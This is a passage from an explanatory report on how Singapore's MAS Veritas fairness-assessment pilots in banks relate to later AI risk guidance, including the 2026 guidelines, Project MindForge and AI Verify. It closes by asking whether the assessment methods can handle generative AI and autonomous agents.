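The sorter is usually harmless. But if the bank started using it for complaints, and it misdirected letters in Tamil more often than letters in English, an appeal against a refused loan could sit in the wrong queue for weeks. The potential harm would have grown even though the software hadn't changed, so a bank should rate each use rather than the software itself, and rate it again whenever the use changes. Someone other than the model's owner should also check a sample of the low ratings, because a low rating saves the owner a lot of work.

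The banks' own descriptions partly fit this lesson. Eng told The Asian Banker that the explanation UOB requires depends on the risk of the decision, and that a bank must be able to explain a lending decision. Hardoon regards explanation as non-negotiable where the law requires it, the impact is material, or the decision affects customers or markets. HSBC, by contrast, reviews generative and other novel uses before the pilot phase. Novelty is a poor guide to harm, because a conventional credit score is decades-old technology and can still shut people out of borrowing. HSBC has to rely on its other controls to catch that kind of harm.

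### Training the people who do the work

MAS's remaining lesson concerns responsible AI practices and training for "the new generation of AI professionals". The assessment requires knowing both how to compute an equal-opportunity gap and when a bank can justify one. Data scientists may lack the second kind of knowledge and compliance officers the first, so it helps if they can talk to each other.

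DBS offers practitioners an online course on fairness in AI governance and teaches all new employees about PURE, according to its *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance*. In its principles, HSBC promises training in the limitations of AI systems as well as their capabilities. At Standard Chartered, Rahim emphasised teaching staff to write good prompts and to accept that they remain accountable for what they produce with generative AI. Those skills are useful for the bank's tens of thousands of users, but they wouldn't equip anyone to assess a credit model.

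According to Celent, DBS staff had completed over 118,000 training modules on data and AI governance. Completions measure attendance rather than what staff learned. A bank could test whether the training works by giving trained and untrained reviewers the same model with a planted flaw, such as the use of postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, and comparing how many in each group find it.

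## Which lessons from the pilots did later guidance take up?

Two of the three lessons, on matching governance to risk and on training, closely match what MAS now expects of every financial institution. The third, on using one framework across countries, matches only loosely. It is much harder to tell whether the pilots influenced these expectations, because some of the advice predates the pilots.

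### The 2026 guidelines

MAS's Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026, cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Xinhua, the key expectations are that firms oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks across the AI life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk.

According to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, the board and senior management are responsible for oversight and should set the firm's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to take), frameworks and policies. A board might decide whether any model may refuse loan applicants without human review, but it wouldn't pick the cutoff for a loan model.

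CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are responsible for the AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or operates it. A bank that buys a scoring model, for example, can't refer a rejected applicant to the vendor instead of answering for the decision itself. Firms were already responsible for external models under the 2018 FEAT principles, so this expectation may not have come from the pilots.

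The guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capabilities apply a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. This order makes sense because a bank has to know which AI it uses before it can test it. Fairness testing would normally count as a life cycle control and training as a capability, so both probably have the later deadline.

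MAS guidelines in general are not law, so a bank that ignores one commits no offence and pays no fine, but MAS can count this against the bank when assessing its risk. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the 2025 draft as less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but detailed enough to require "major compliance uplift exercises".

The draft builds on the FEAT principles with more rigorous expectations, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Understanding the MAS Consultation Paper on AI risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2025). Building on the principles doesn't mean requiring a FEAT assessment. None of the four key expectations mentions one, or the Veritas methodology, though such a short list would omit most details of the guidelines. MAS also lets firms decide how to meet the expectations, which would fit badly with a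 compulsory method. Tan reports that respondents to the consultation expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach, which is unsurprising if most of them were firms that would have to comply. One bank could presumably submit a FEAT assessment as evidence that it manages the risks of its loan model, and another could submit its own test.

### What MAS found in banks in 2024

The 2025 draft covered oversight, risk management systems and policies, life cycle controls, and capabilities, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). MAS had used much the same outline in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), its paper on a review of selected banks. MAS carried out the review in mid-2024, a year after the pilots reported, so the paper is a useful check on what banks were doing by then.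 However, it gives a favourable picture because MAS set out to collect good practices. MAS reports these practices with words like "most" and "some" instead of numbers, and doesn't say which banks it chose.

Most of the banks had written central principles on responsible AI, including fair and transparent use. A number had set up forums where risk, legal, technology, audit and business staff considered AI together. But only "some" had mapped their principles to key controls, and the controls to the functions responsible for them. For example, the control for the principle that customers can appeal might be a second review by someone able to reverse the decision, and the responsible function might be customer service. The pilots had been about this kind of work, but a year later it was apparently not yet standard even among the banks MAS had selected.

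The review also describes the difficulty of deciding what counts as AI, which banks must do before any assessment. Most banks extended the definitions in their model risk policies, and the staff who control model risk sometimes made the final decision. Most banks then kept an inventory of their AI, which helped confine each system to its approved purpose, country and conditions. For the document sorter in the earlier example, an inventory entry limited to routine letters would give someone a reason to object if a department started using the sorter for complaints. This would require the department to check the entry, or someone else to check how the department uses the sorter.

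Banks decided how much control a system needed by considering its effect on the bank and other stakeholders, its complexity, and how much the bank relied on it. Testing could include fairness assessments and separate checks on sub-populations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions*. So ordinary model testing included parts of a FEAT assessment.

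### From Veritas to MindForge

MAS announced Project MindForge on 22 June 2023, four days before it announced the results of the pilots. Veritas drives the project, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge*, and the project's first phase was about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A group of banks and technology companies wrote a risk framework for generative AI and a reference architecture, which lists the components a firm needs to build generative AI systems. MAS dates the framework to November 2023, and the full white paper followed in May 2024.

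The second phase added insurers and asset managers, and extended the work to traditional AI and to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It produced a toolkit that MAS released on 20 March 2026. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) describes a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies. Unlike the Veritas Toolkit, which is software, this one consists of documents.

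Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* lists the 17 considerations in the executive handbook. Several resemble parts of a FEAT assessment, such as checking that a use case and its data are compatible with ethical standards, testing the use case before deployment, and monitoring it afterwards. Others concern the whole organisation, such as adding AI to the firm's risk appetite and vetting its suppliers.

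Five of the seven pilot institutions (DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Standard Chartered and UOB) took part in both phases of MindForge. The other two, BNY Mellon and Singlife, are on neither membership list. The second phase included eight insurers but not Singlife, the only insurer that had tried to fit the Veritas methodology into its governance, so any lessons from its pilot would have had to reach the others another way.

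The named case studies cover DBS, Julius Baer and Prudential, and only DBS was a pilot institution. Its case study describes a framework for responsible data use, a central repository of models, and oversight that depends on how material a use case is. One example is CodeBuddy, a generative AI assistant for programmers, which DBS deployed in phases with human oversight. CodeBuddy is a reasonable example of phased deployment, but it doesn't decide which customers get loans, so it is little help to a bank looking for an example of a fairness assessment to follow.

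### The three lessons compared

| Lesson from the pilots | MAS's 2024 review | MindForge executive handbook | 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One framework across countries | Consistent standards across the bank; approval can depend on the country | No separate consideration on countries | Apply at group level |
| Governance matched to risk | Controls depend on how material the risk is | Measures increase with AI risk | Firms apply them in proportion to risk |
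| Training in responsible AI | Training for staff and senior executives | Skills, knowledge and culture for employees | Expectations on capabilities, by October 2028 |

The agreement shown in the table is weak evidence that the pilots influenced later guidance. A citation would be stronger evidence, and the 2024 review comes closest to providing one. It cites the FEAT principles and credits Veritas with assessment methodologies, a toolkit and case studies. But that short history doesn't mention the pilots, although MAS had run them and published a white paper on them 18 months earlier.

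All the later documents agree most clearly on proportionality, or matching governance to risk, but this is also the lesson to which the pilots contributed least. PwC had found the same idea in the FEAT principles in 2018, and McCalman recommended it for fairness assessments in 2021. MAS would almost certainly have included it in its guidelines even without the pilots.

Similarly, banks had an obvious reason to train people after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, with or without advice from Veritas. MAS's release on the pilots focused on training a new generation of AI professionals, and the 2024 review extends the lesson to senior executives, who approve systems they didn't build and may not understand.

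The lesson about consistency across countries appears least in later guidance. It would have been the best sign of the pilots' influence, because it reflects the particular problems of the large international banks that took part. In the 2024 review, consistency mostly means that a bank's departments follow the same standards. According to Digital Policy Alert, the 2026 guidelines apply at group level, which would normally include the foreign subsidiaries of a Singaporean bank such as DBS. MAS has no such authority over the worldwide operations of London-based HSBC, so whether to use a single framework is still mainly HSBC's choice.

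The later guidance also has a different starting point from the pilots. The seven institutions began with a method for assessing one system and then looked for where to fit it in. A bank following the newer documents begins with an inventory and a risk rating, then chooses its tests. This is probably easier to run across hundreds of systems. The danger is that the bank will rate risks by what they cost the bank. The 2024 review's opening list of potential risks covers financial, operational, regulatory and reputational risks, and the examples for all four describe losses or trouble for the bank. If a model wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant who doesn't complain, the bank may lose almost nothing. Elsewhere the review mentions harm to consumers, and its risk ratings cover the effect on stakeholders, so a careful bank would count that applicant. FEAT makes the applicant harder to overlook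 because its fairness questions start with the people who could be harmed.

### Veritas inside AI Verify

The clearest reuse of Veritas is outside financial regulation. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, MAS was working with Singapore's media and data protection authorities in 2022 to add the Veritas toolkit to their general framework for testing AI. AI Verify, the toolkit that came out of that framework, now includes the Veritas tests.

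A phone company deciding which customers can pay for a handset in instalments could use these tests, because its fairness problem is much like a lender's. Like the banks, it would also need someone with the authority to act on the results. A company could easily miss this if it ran the tests but skipped the separate process checklists. The plan to reuse the Veritas toolkit in AI Verify came more than a year before the pilots' results, so the reuse is evidence that Veritas was useful, but not that the pilots were.

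### Can the method assess generative AI?

Veritas designed its methods for models that give each customer a score or a yes-or-no answer. A bank might instead give its loan officers a language model that reads an application, writes a summary and recommends a decision. The toolkit can't compute an equal-opportunity gap from written summaries. Two accurate summaries of the same application can leave different impressions, and the bank's records don't show which impression was right.

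Personal attributes are also harder to leave out. If the file contains the applicant's name and a letter from her employer, these can reveal her gender even after the bank deletes the gender field. In its 2024 review, MAS adds that generative models lack established explanation techniques, that their training data are often opaque, and that bias in their outputs is hard to evaluate. The bank could ask the model to explain its recommendation, but a fluent explanation may not describe how the model produced it.

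Much of the assessment still works. The bank can still write down what the system is for, whom it could harm, who approved it and how a customer can appeal. It can also design a new test for Part C, the part that measures disadvantage. In an invented example, it takes 200 old applications and makes two copies of each that differ only in the applicant's name, one typical of group A and one of group B. The model recommends approving 130 of the first set and 118 of the second:

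Name gap = 130/200 − 118/200 = 65% − 59% = 6 percentage points.

A generative model may answer differently when it reads the same file twice, so the bank also needs to run identical copies several times. If those runs often differ by six points, the names may not have caused the gap. A model could also pass the test by ignoring names, yet still penalise people with short credit histories, who might be more common in group B. To detect this, the bank has to compare final loan decisions between groups, as it would for a conventional model. That comparison is worth keeping because it works regardless of what kind of software advised the loan officer.

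### Can it assess agents?

An AI agent might read a customer's complaint, look up the account, decide whether a charge was wrong and refund it, all without asking anyone. Small errors accumulate across these steps. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time will complete the whole task correctly only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Each step would look accurate when tested separately, so the bank should assess the whole task, as with the chain of lending models, and compare how often customers in each group get the refund they were owed.

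Speed is a harder problem. A monthly comparison between groups may be adequate for a loan model, but an agent could wrongly refuse thousands of refunds before the next one. The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". An appeal may also come too late if the agent has already sent money to a fraudster. The bank is still responsible for the mistake under the accountability principles, but it needs other controls to stop the payment.

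MAS and financial firms have started work on such controls. Lim (2026), in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, reports on their July 2026 framework, which they developed under BuildFin.ai, MAS's programme for responsible AI in finance. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reports that agents could face more safety checks before they carry out a task. A check at that point can prevent a bad action, which neither an assessment before launch nor a monthly report can reliably do.

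Banks' use of AI has changed quickly. In mid-2024, MAS found that the banks it reviewed were focusing on generative AI that helped their staff rather than applications that dealt directly with customers. Two years later, The Business Times reported that financial firms were already using agents in customer service and fraud detection. In November 2026, Gan Kim Yong's *Ministerial Keynote* (2026) made safe agentic transactions one of three national AI missions for finance. The 2026 guidelines already apply to agents, and MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents it needs.
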